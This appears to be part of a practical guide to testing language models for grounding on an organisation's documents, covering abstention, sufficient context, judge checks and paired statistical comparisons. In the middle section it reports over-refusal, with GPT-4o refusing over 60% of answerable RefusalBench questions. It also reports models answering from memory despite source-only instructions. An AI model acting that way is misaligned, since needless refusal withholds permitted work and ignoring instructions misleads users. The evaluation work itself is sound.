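|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31.1 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.2 | 2.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25.3 | 1.4 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 18.0 | 0.8 |
| Mixtral | 9.4 | 3.3 |
| Mistral | 5.2 | 0.8 |

GPT-4o did best, but it still tried to answer more than two-thirds of the questions it should have declined. When it abstained, it was usually right: its rates correspond to about 133 correct abstentions and 45 wrong ones. Mixtral's rates correspond to about 40 correct abstentions and 64 wrong ones, so when it abstained, the source more often than not contained the answer.

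These models are from 2024, and the judge had to label each response either as an attempt or as a statement that the model couldn't answer. A response that gave some related facts and then said what was missing fits neither label well, although it may be the most useful kind.

*RefusalBench* reports very different results for GPT-4o. The benchmark uses language models to damage answerable questions in 176 ways, such as deleting the key fact or adding a contradiction. It also includes slight changes that a competent reader could resolve, so models should still answer. When each question came with a single source text, GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it refused more than 60% of those it should have answered.

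The same model seems to answer too readily in one test and refuse too readily in the other. The set-ups probably explain much of this difference. *RefusalBench* gave the model a list of reasons for refusing, and even its answerable questions contained a small flaw. Sorodoc and colleagues asked for a full answer from about 15 passages, most of which were related to the question. A buyer should therefore not expect a model's abstention rate in one set-up to hold in another.

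The number of passages seems to matter a great deal. On average, models in *RefusalBench* recognised a missing key fact 88% of the time with a single source text, but only 29% of the time with the multi-passage questions it took from GaRAGe, where they answered anyway 57% of the time. Recognition of contradictions also fell, from 83% to 42%. Part of the drop may come from the test itself, since an expert who checked samples approved 93% of the single-text items and 88% of the others, but that difference is too small to explain most of it. Several related passages give a model material for an answer, even when none of them answers the question.

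Neither longer reasoning nor larger model size consistently improved refusal accuracy. Letting Claude 4 Sonnet reason for up to 4,096 tokens raised its accuracy by less than one percentage point. Qwen models stayed below 17% at every size up to 72 billion parameters, though Llama 3.1's accuracy about tripled between 8 and 70 billion.

### When is a source sufficient?

To test what a model does when the source lacks the answer, someone has to decide whether the answer is missing. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a source as sufficient if a plausible answer to the question exists given the information in it. A source that says only "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient for the question "Which country does Ali live in?", because there is also a Paris in Texas. The source would be sufficient if it added that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

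This definition doesn't require knowing the right answer, so a model can apply it to new questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. Joren and colleagues then used it to label existing test sets, and found that 55.4% of the questions they took from Musique, a set of supposedly answerable questions with passages, had insufficient sources. A model that properly abstained on those questions would lose points on an ordinary accuracy score.

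All the models tested often gave wrong answers where they should have abstained. But when the sources were insufficient, the leading models still answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time, depending on the model and the question set. Some of these correct answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. For others, the models combined the source with stored knowledge. For example, one question was about an actress in the film *Claudine's Return* who had played a certain role in a television series. The source listed the film's actresses but not their television roles, so the model had to supply those from stored knowledge.

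Joren and colleagues count these answers as successes because they want a model to answer whenever the source and its own knowledge are enough together. Under a source-only instruction, however, these answers are failures. The simplest remedy is to have a second model check whether the source is sufficient and block the answer if it isn't. Joren and colleagues consider this too strict because it also blocks correct answers. They instead combine the check with the model's own confidence, which raised the share of correct answers among those the model gave by 2% to 10%. For a law firm that must be able to point to a document for every claim, blocking every answer that lacks a sufficient source is the better remedy.

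Shin, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *ERA*, make a similar choice when they train models to abstain. They sort questions by whether the model knows the answer and whether the passages contain it. Their targets differ from a source-only standard in one of the four cases:

| Does the model know the answer? | Do the passages contain it? | ERA's target | Source-only target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Answer | Answer |
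| No | Yes | Answer | Answer |
| Yes | No | Answer from memory | Abstain |
| No | No | Abstain | Abstain |

Their method makes one estimate from the question alone and another from the question with its passages. Each estimate divides a total of 1 between S (an answer has support), U (it has none) and a remainder for uncertainty. The conflict between the two is

κ = S(memory) × U(passages) + U(memory) × S(passages)

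If memory gives S = 0.7 and U = 0.1, and the passages give S = 0.2 and U = 0.6, then κ = 0.42 + 0.02 = 0.44. Training puts more weight on examples with a high κ, unless the estimate from the passages is too uncertain. The model therefore learns most from cases where its memory and the passages clearly conflict on whether it can answer.

After this training, Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 76% of the questions that neither memory nor the passages could answer, but only 51% of its abstentions were on such questions. Qwen3-8B was more selective. It abstained on 41% of such questions, and they made up 72% of its abstentions. Both models balanced answering and abstaining better overall with this training than with the earlier methods in the comparison.

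These results mean something different for a buyer who instructs the model to answer only from the sources. Some of the abstentions counted as wrong for Llama were on questions whose answers were in its memory but not in the passages, so abstaining was right under that instruction. After the training, Qwen correctly answered 61% of such questions, compared with 38% after the best-performing earlier method. Shin and colleagues report this as better resistance to poor search results, but every one of those answers would break a source-only instruction.

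### Guessing without a source

Researchers can also count how often a model guesses when it has no source. No study appears to show that models that rarely guess in this setting also rarely guess when they are given a source, so a low count is not yet a good reason to choose a model for document work.

The closest comparison, by Joren and colleagues, suggests that it may not:

| Model | Abstained without sources (%) | Abstained with sources (%) |
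|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100 | 18.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1 | 52.0 |
| GPT-4o | 34.4 | 31.2 |

Abstentions should fall when a model receives sources, because it can then answer more questions. But of the three models tested, Gemini went from abstaining most without sources to abstaining least with them. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any source, even an unhelpful one, may make a model more confident. Three models from 2024 are too few for a firm conclusion, but their results are consistent with the December 2025 FACTS results, in which models that declined more questions when answering from memory were no better grounded in documents.

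### Missing files

Sometimes a whole document is missing, as when a model working as an agent has to open several files and one of them isn't there. The model should tell the user, just as it should point out a missing fact.

A failure to mention a missing file can be harder to catch than an invented fact. Suppose someone asks for the latest end date among five contracts and the model can open only four. Every date in its answer may be accurate and sourced, yet the answer could be wrong because the unread contract may end later. A judge that sees only the four files and the answer would find no error.

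One easy precaution is to instruct the model to list every file it was asked to use and say whether it could read each one. A program can then compare that list with the folder's contents.

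## How to compare models for grounding on your own documents

Published scores can cut the choice to three or four models, but rankings change with the task, so an organisation still has to test those models on its own documents. Testing can be cheap. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Bal and Puhan (2026) ran 250 medical questions through six set-ups and scored every answer with GPT-4o-mini for about $11. Larger models and long reasoning cost more, but people's time is likely to be the main expense.

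### 1. Collect real questions and add harder ones

The best test questions come from help-desk logs, emails and search boxes, with their vague wording left in. People who write their own usually have the document open, so they borrow its phrases and ask only questions it can answer.

Someone who knows the subject should write down the right answer to each question and where it appears. This also exposes faults in the documents. *MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) describes a research assistant that scientific groups can run on their own computers. An audit of the papers its users had uploaded flagged 22% of the records for wrong titles, and after allowing for false alarms, about one record in seven was wrong. A model that cites such a record correctly will look as if it has cited the wrong paper.

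The test also needs items where a fact in the source has been altered or the answer is missing, to reveal when a model answers from memory. A third kind worth adding has a source that is true but applies to the wrong year, place or person. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) contains 959 multiple-choice questions of this kind. For example, the question might be about California's minimum wage in January 2015, while the source gives the figure for January 2016.

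Six small open models gave the wrong-scope answer in 29% of cases, even though they had answered the same questions correctly without a source. When the right passage was also provided, they did so less than 1% of the time. The risky case for the Harrowby organisers is therefore a search that returns only last year's notice.

The order of passages can also affect a model's answer. Wang and colleagues gave models a correct passage and a false one. The models chose the false answer 38% of the time when the false passage came first and 4% when it came second. For each test item, every model should get the passages in the same order, and the position of the key passage should vary between items.

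If models answer many of the missing-answer items correctly, the sources may still contain the answers, or the models may be able to answer without the sources. Fischer and colleagues removed 49 papers from their collection to test whether models would abstain. They later found that a second index, added after they wrote the removal procedure, still held the text. They also had to turn off web access. Once the models had no access to the papers, each of the three answered only 4% of the questions correctly.

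### 2. Keep everything except the model the same

Every model should get the same passages, prompt and length limit. *A Comparative Study of Language Models for Khmer Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering* (Ros, Pov and colleagues, 2026) did this with five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and 200 questions about Cambodian telecoms documents. The share of claims supported by the passages ranged from 56% to 86% across the models. Because the search method and prompt were fixed, most of that gap must come from the models.

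Longer answers have more chances to contain an error, and models don't always keep to a length limit, so the results should include the actual word counts. Reasoning effort is harder to equalise, since one company's "high" setting may be quite different from another's. A practical solution is to choose settings at which the models cost about the same per answer, or reply within the time users will accept.

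The prompt should give the model an exact phrase for abstaining, so that a program can count abstentions. Zhang and colleagues used "I don't know" and also warned the models that the passages might not support an answer. Bal and Puhan used "Insufficient evidence in provided sources." Their prompt also required a disclaimer that the answer was not medical advice. No passage supports that disclaimer, so anyone who requires a similar one needs to tell the judge to ignore it.

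It helps to count each model's blank and cut-off answers before looking at any scores. In one set-up that Fischer and colleagues tested, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b ended 162 of 199 attempts without giving an answer. Its accuracy there was 10%, compared with 41% when it had no documents. A reader who saw only the 10% would think the model had misread the documents.

### 3. Run each model with and without the source-only instruction

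A model may be well grounded because it tends to keep to documents anyway, or because it responds strongly to the instruction. Running each item both ways separates the two. Suppose the results for models A and B are:

| Model | Grounded without the instruction | Grounded with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 92% | +12 points |
| B | 88% | 90% | +2 points |

B has the better default grounding, with 12 ungrounded answers per hundred compared with A's 20. A responds more to the instruction, which reduces its ungrounded answers to 8 per hundred and B's to 10. A's 2-point lead with the instruction could easily be chance, because the margin of error on 500 items is about 3.5 points if we treat the two scores as separate samples.

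If the organisation writes the prompt and users can't change it, the two models are about equally good, and the organisation can choose between them on price or speed. If staff write their own prompts and often forget the instruction, B is the safer choice. Testing only prompts that include the instruction would not have revealed this difference.

A test of a grounding instruction must change only the instruction. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) frankly describes a comparison that changed more than that. The study asked six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google questions and scored their answers from 0 to 1 for overlap with the correct ones. One group of prompts supplied facts from a database and told the model to use nothing else. The comparison group had neither the facts nor the instruction, so a difference in scores could come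 from either.

Canedo retracted a finding that giving models the facts lowered their scores by 0.34 on questions that needed four steps. In that comparison, only the models without the facts were free to answer from memory. When Canedo gave both groups the same instruction, the facts raised scores by 0.27 on three-step questions and by 0.15 on four-step questions, though there were only 12 four-step questions, too few to be sure of that result.

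A second problem could not be repaired in the same way. The prompt with the instruction also required a line starting "Answer:", while the freer prompt let models reply in prose. The scoring program looked for that line first and tried to read the prose if it found none. The instruction seemed to lower scores by 0.045 with this fallback on and to raise them by 0.039 with it off. Both results were statistically significant, even though they came from the same answers. The remedy is to ask for the same format in both conditions and check by hand that the program reads answers from both equally well.

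The judge also needs the same definition of support in both conditions, so it is best to hide the source-only instruction from it.

The results from Wang and colleagues show why counting how often the instruction prevents a bad answer isn't enough. They told models to use only evidence that applied to the question and to abstain if there was none. The table gives averages for the six models. The remaining answers were other wrong options.

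| Source supplied | Instruction | Correct (%) | Misled (%) | Abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong scope | No | 56.8 | 29.3 | 12.2 |
| Wrong scope | Yes | 7.0 | 15.1 | 77.9 |
| Correct | No | 98.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Correct | Yes | 91.3 | 3.1 | 0.8 |

With a wrong-scope source, the correct answers came from memory, so their fall is the intended effect of the instruction. With the correct source, the fall from 98.7% to 91.3% is a real drawback. Hardly any of it came from abstentions; the models mostly picked wrong options, perhaps because a long instruction confused small models that had to reply with a single letter.

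The models behind these averages differed widely. With the instruction and the correct source, Qwen3-8B was right 78% of the time and Qwen3-32B 99%. With a wrong-scope source, Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 94% of the questions and OLMo 2 13B on 29%. These were small models with thinking turned off, so the figures may not carry over to a current commercial model, but the differences are a good reason to measure the instruction's effect on each model separately.

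### 4. Score grounding, completeness and abstention separately

The right response depends on the item, so each kind needs its own count.

| Item | Right response | Faults to count |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | A complete answer from the source | Unsupported or contradicted claims, missing facts, needless abstentions |
| Altered fact | The source's version | The remembered version, both versions, abstentions |
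| Missing answer | Abstention | Any answer |
| Source with the wrong scope | Abstention | The source's answer, an answer from memory |

To make completeness easy to score, the person who writes the reference answer can also list the facts that a good reply must contain.

A single score can leave out a lot. In the Khmer study, Qwen3.5 9B had the highest faithfulness score, 0.859, just ahead of SeaLLMs-v3 7B at 0.846. But on a measure of how well answers matched the experts' answers, SeaLLMs scored 0.599 and Qwen3.5 only 0.480. Most buyers would prefer SeaLLMs.

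Some faithfulness scores barely measure whether the sources support an answer. Bal and Puhan used one from the software package DeepEval, which gave GPT-4o-mini between 0.893 and 0.902 when the model had medical passages to answer from. When they removed the passages, the score rose to 0.978, because DeepEval looks for claims that contradict the passages and there were no passages left to contradict. A separate score for how well the answer addressed the question fell from about 0.7 to 0.29.

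Anyone can repeat this check in a few minutes by taking some answers full of specific claims, removing the sources and scoring the answers again. A measure of support should fall close to zero. If it stays high, the measure doesn't distinguish grounded answers from invented ones.

The opposite fault occurs when the judge is given less source text than the model was. Fischer and colleagues at first found that their full system grounded its answers no better than a simple search, and the result held for two models over three runs. But their log had left out the passages from two of the system's tools, so the judge marked claims from those passages as unsupported. Once the log was complete, the full system did better than the simple search. Repeating a test doesn't reveal a fault that every run shares. If a judge rejects a sentence the model copied word for word from a document, the log is the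 first thing to check.

### 5. Have people label answers from every model

The judge's error rates can differ between models, so people should check some of each model's answers without knowing which model wrote them or what the judge decided. Two people should label some of the same answers, because frequent disagreement usually means the definition of support is unclear.

It makes sense to sample the judge's passes and fails separately, as fails are usually rarer. Suppose the judge passes 450 of a model's 500 answers. People check all 50 fails and find that 15 were really grounded. They also check 50 of the passes and reject 4. The estimated number of grounded answers is then

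450 × 46/50 + 15 = 429

or 86%, compared with the judge's 90%. The margin of error is nearly 7 points, because so much depends on those 50 passes. A close contest needs more labels than that.

A judge that works well on one task may not work well on another. Before using MiniCheck, a small judge, Fischer and colleagues tested it on answers that people had already labelled. They measured the chance that it would score a random faithful answer above a random unfaithful one, where guessing gives 50%. The chance was 95% for question answering, but only 71% to 72% for summaries and descriptions of data.

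Another useful check is to score the same answers again with a different judge model. Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, scored four RAG systems with GPT-5.1 and again with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The scores changed, but the systems ranked in the same order. This is only partly reassuring for comparing models, because GPT-5.1 wrote the answers for all four systems. A judge could still favour one model's style when the answers come from different models.

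If people overturn the judge's verdicts much more often for one model than for another, the judge's comparison of the two is unreliable. People's labels are then the better evidence, even though there are fewer of them.

### 6. Compare the models on the same items

Take a new test with 500 items. Model A gives a grounded answer on 450 of them and model B on 425.

| | B grounded | B not grounded | Total |
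|---|---|---|---|
| A grounded | 405 | 45 | 450 |
| A not grounded | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 425 | 75 | 500 |

A is ahead by 5 points. If all we had were the two totals, we would have to treat them as separate samples. The standard error, a measure of how far chance typically moves the result, would be

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 500 + 0.85 × 0.15 / 500) ≈ 2.1 points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 0.9 to 9.1 points.

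A *paired* comparison uses the fact that both models answered the same questions. Each item scores 1 if only A passes, −1 if only B passes, and 0 if they do equally well. The standard error of the average is

√( [ (45 + 20) / 500 − 0.05² ] / 500 ) ≈ 1.6 points

With pairing, the interval is 1.9 to 8.1 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this a "free" gain in precision. The same questions tend to be hard for different models, so pairing removes the variation that comes from drawing a hard or easy set. Without pairing, the same precision would take about 850 items.

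### Several questions about one document

These formulas assume that the items are independent, but ten questions about one badly scanned contract are related, since a model that misreads the contract may get them all wrong. Miller recalculated the standard errors of some Anthropic models' scores on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages made the standard errors three times as large.

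To make the same correction here, take each item's score of 1, 0 or −1 and subtract the average difference, 0.05. Add up the results for each document. Then, with n items and S as the sum for one document,

standard error = √(ΣS²) / n

Suppose the 500 items come from 50 documents, with ten questions each, and scores within a document have a correlation of 0.2. The standard error grows by a factor of about 1.7, and the interval for A's lead becomes −0.2 to 10.2 points, so it is no longer clear that A is better. Using more documents with fewer questions each will usually give a more precise comparison for the same work.

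### How many items are enough

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ between two models, a test needs about

n = 7.85 × v / δ²

independent items, where v is the variance of the paired scores. In the example, v is the part in square brackets, 0.1275. If the models disagree on 13% of items, as they do here, the test needs about 400 items to detect a difference of 5 points, 1,100 for 3 points and 2,500 for 2 points. Miller gets a similar figure from different assumptions, 969 questions for a 3-point difference.

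Few organisations need to write 2,500 questions. A 2-point difference in grounding seldom matters much, so a buyer with 400 good questions can treat models that score within a few points of each other as tied and choose the cheaper one.

Comparing more models makes a false result more likely, because six models form 15 pairs and each pair carries a 5% risk of error. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six models on 1,497 questions and concluded that claims about rank need both pairing and a correction for the number of comparisons. The simplest correction divides the 5% by 15, which widens each interval by half. If the items were independent, the corrected interval for A's 5-point lead would run from 0.3 to 9.7 points, just excluding zero. *evalci* (2026) describes a free Python library that handles pairing,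 shared documents and multiple comparisons.

### What repeated runs add

A model can answer the same question differently each time, so part of the difference between two models is luck in the answers. Running each item several times and averaging reduces that part. It does nothing about the luck of which questions are in the test. With K runs per item,

variance of the difference = (question variance + answer variance / K) / n

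Running each model twice is enough to estimate its answer variance, which is half the share of items whose verdict changes between runs. If that share is 6.4% for both A and B, the answer variance is 0.032 for each and 0.064 combined, about half of the 0.1275 in the example.

| Test | Answers per model | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 items, one run | 500 | 3.1 |
| 500 items, four runs | 2,000 | 2.5 |
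| 500 items, any number of runs | No limit | At least 2.2 |
| 2,000 items, one run | 2,000 | 1.6 |

New questions are better than repeats, but a few repeats are worthwhile when no new questions are available. The four verdicts on one item must be averaged into a single score, since counting them as separate items would make the result look more precise than it is.

Miller advises against removing the variation by setting the model's *temperature*, which controls the randomness of its wording, to zero, unless the organisation will use the model that way. At zero, the model may always correctly answer a question that it would get right only 60% of the time in use, which would make it look better than it is.

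Comparing two runs of one model is also a good test of the whole procedure, which should find no real difference between them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a check, and cites work which found that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. Fischer and colleagues ran one model twice on 199 questions, a day apart, and its accuracy differed by 3.5 points, so they ignored differences of less than about 3 points. If the two runs differ by more than the margin of error, something has changed between them, such as the passages, the provider's version of the model or the judge.

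### 7. Test the model inside the system that will use it

Giving every model the same passages is the fairest way to compare them, but the model that does best may not stay ahead when models have to search for themselves. Fischer and colleagues tested two versions of Alibaba's Qwen on 199 questions about biology papers. In the plain set-up, a search supplied five documents and the model answered immediately. In the full system, the model could search again, read whole papers and check a figure in a second source. The table shows the average share of claims supported by the passages each set-up retrieved.

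| Model | Plain retrieval | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.28 | 0.54 |

The models tied on grounding under plain retrieval, but Qwen3.6 was 9 points ahead in the full system, with an interval of 4 to 14 points. Their accuracy in the full system was almost the same, at 87%. A buyer who had tested only with plain retrieval, or only accuracy in the full system, would have missed the difference in grounding.

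The full system raised grounding scores by 26 to 34 points over the plain one, a bigger difference than the choice of model made. Some of that gain may come from the scoring. With the full system, the judge had 26 to 38 passages to compare each claim with, rather than five, so it had more chances to find support by mistake. The plain system's scores also seem to include abstentions, since the models declined half to three-quarters of the questions but nearly all 199 answers have a grounding score. The judge may well find no support for a statement like "the documents do not give this value", which would lower the plain scores. Even so, the gain is probably too large for scoring alone to explain.

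A system can also suit some models better than others. The full system raised Qwen3.8's accuracy by 49 points over its unaided score, but gpt-oss-20b's by only 16. If an organisation has spent a year adjusting its prompts and tools for one model, a new model will probably do worse at first. If the new model does well on fixed passages but badly in the system, the system may need adjusting before the model is rejected.

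Improving the search will not necessarily improve grounding. Levy and colleagues varied eight parts of a RAG system and used GPT-5.1 to write all the answers. Across the versions they tested, how well the search ranked the right documents had almost no correlation with how faithful the answers were (−0.01). Search quality depended most on how the system represented text and what it added to each passage, while faithfulness depended more on how the system rewrote questions and whether it checked the evidence before answering.

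Bal and Puhan found the same thing on a smaller scale. Across the five search methods they compared, passage relevance scores ranged from 0.67 to 0.85, while faithfulness stayed between 0.89 and 0.90. However, answers without sources scored even higher on their faithfulness measure.

A model can be completely faithful to the wrong passages, so bad search mostly makes answers less correct and complete. When Canedo replaced the facts for each question with facts for a different one, scores under the source-only instruction fell from 0.58 to almost zero. Adding irrelevant facts around the right ones made no measurable difference.

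So for each failure in the full system, first check whether the search found the answer.

| Did the search find the answer? | What the model did | What to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Made an unsupported claim or abstained | The model or the prompt |
| No | Abstained | The search |
| No | Answered anyway | The search, and the model or prompt |

In the Khmer study, the three passages the search returned included the right one for only 28.5% of the questions, so the faithfulness scores mostly reflect how the models behave when the search fails. An organisation with a better search would need to test again.

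### A template for reporting the results

The report should let a reader repeat the test and see how much of a difference could be chance. One page is usually enough:

| Heading | What to write |
|---|---|
| Models | Exact versions, date, reasoning setting, temperature |
| Items | Number of each kind, number of documents, where the questions came from |
| Set-up | Fixed passages or full system, full prompt, length limit |
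| Grounding | Each model's score with and without the instruction, and how it is defined |
| Difference | Points between models, 95% paired interval, whether it allows for shared documents |
| Completeness | Share of required facts stated, average length of answers |
| Abstention | Share of missing-answer items declined, share of answerable items declined |
| Altered facts | Share following the source, share following memory, share doing neither |
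| Judge | Name and version, agreement with people for each model, number of labels |
| Noise | Runs per item, difference between two runs of the same model |
| Failures | Blank, cut-off and unreadable answers from each model |
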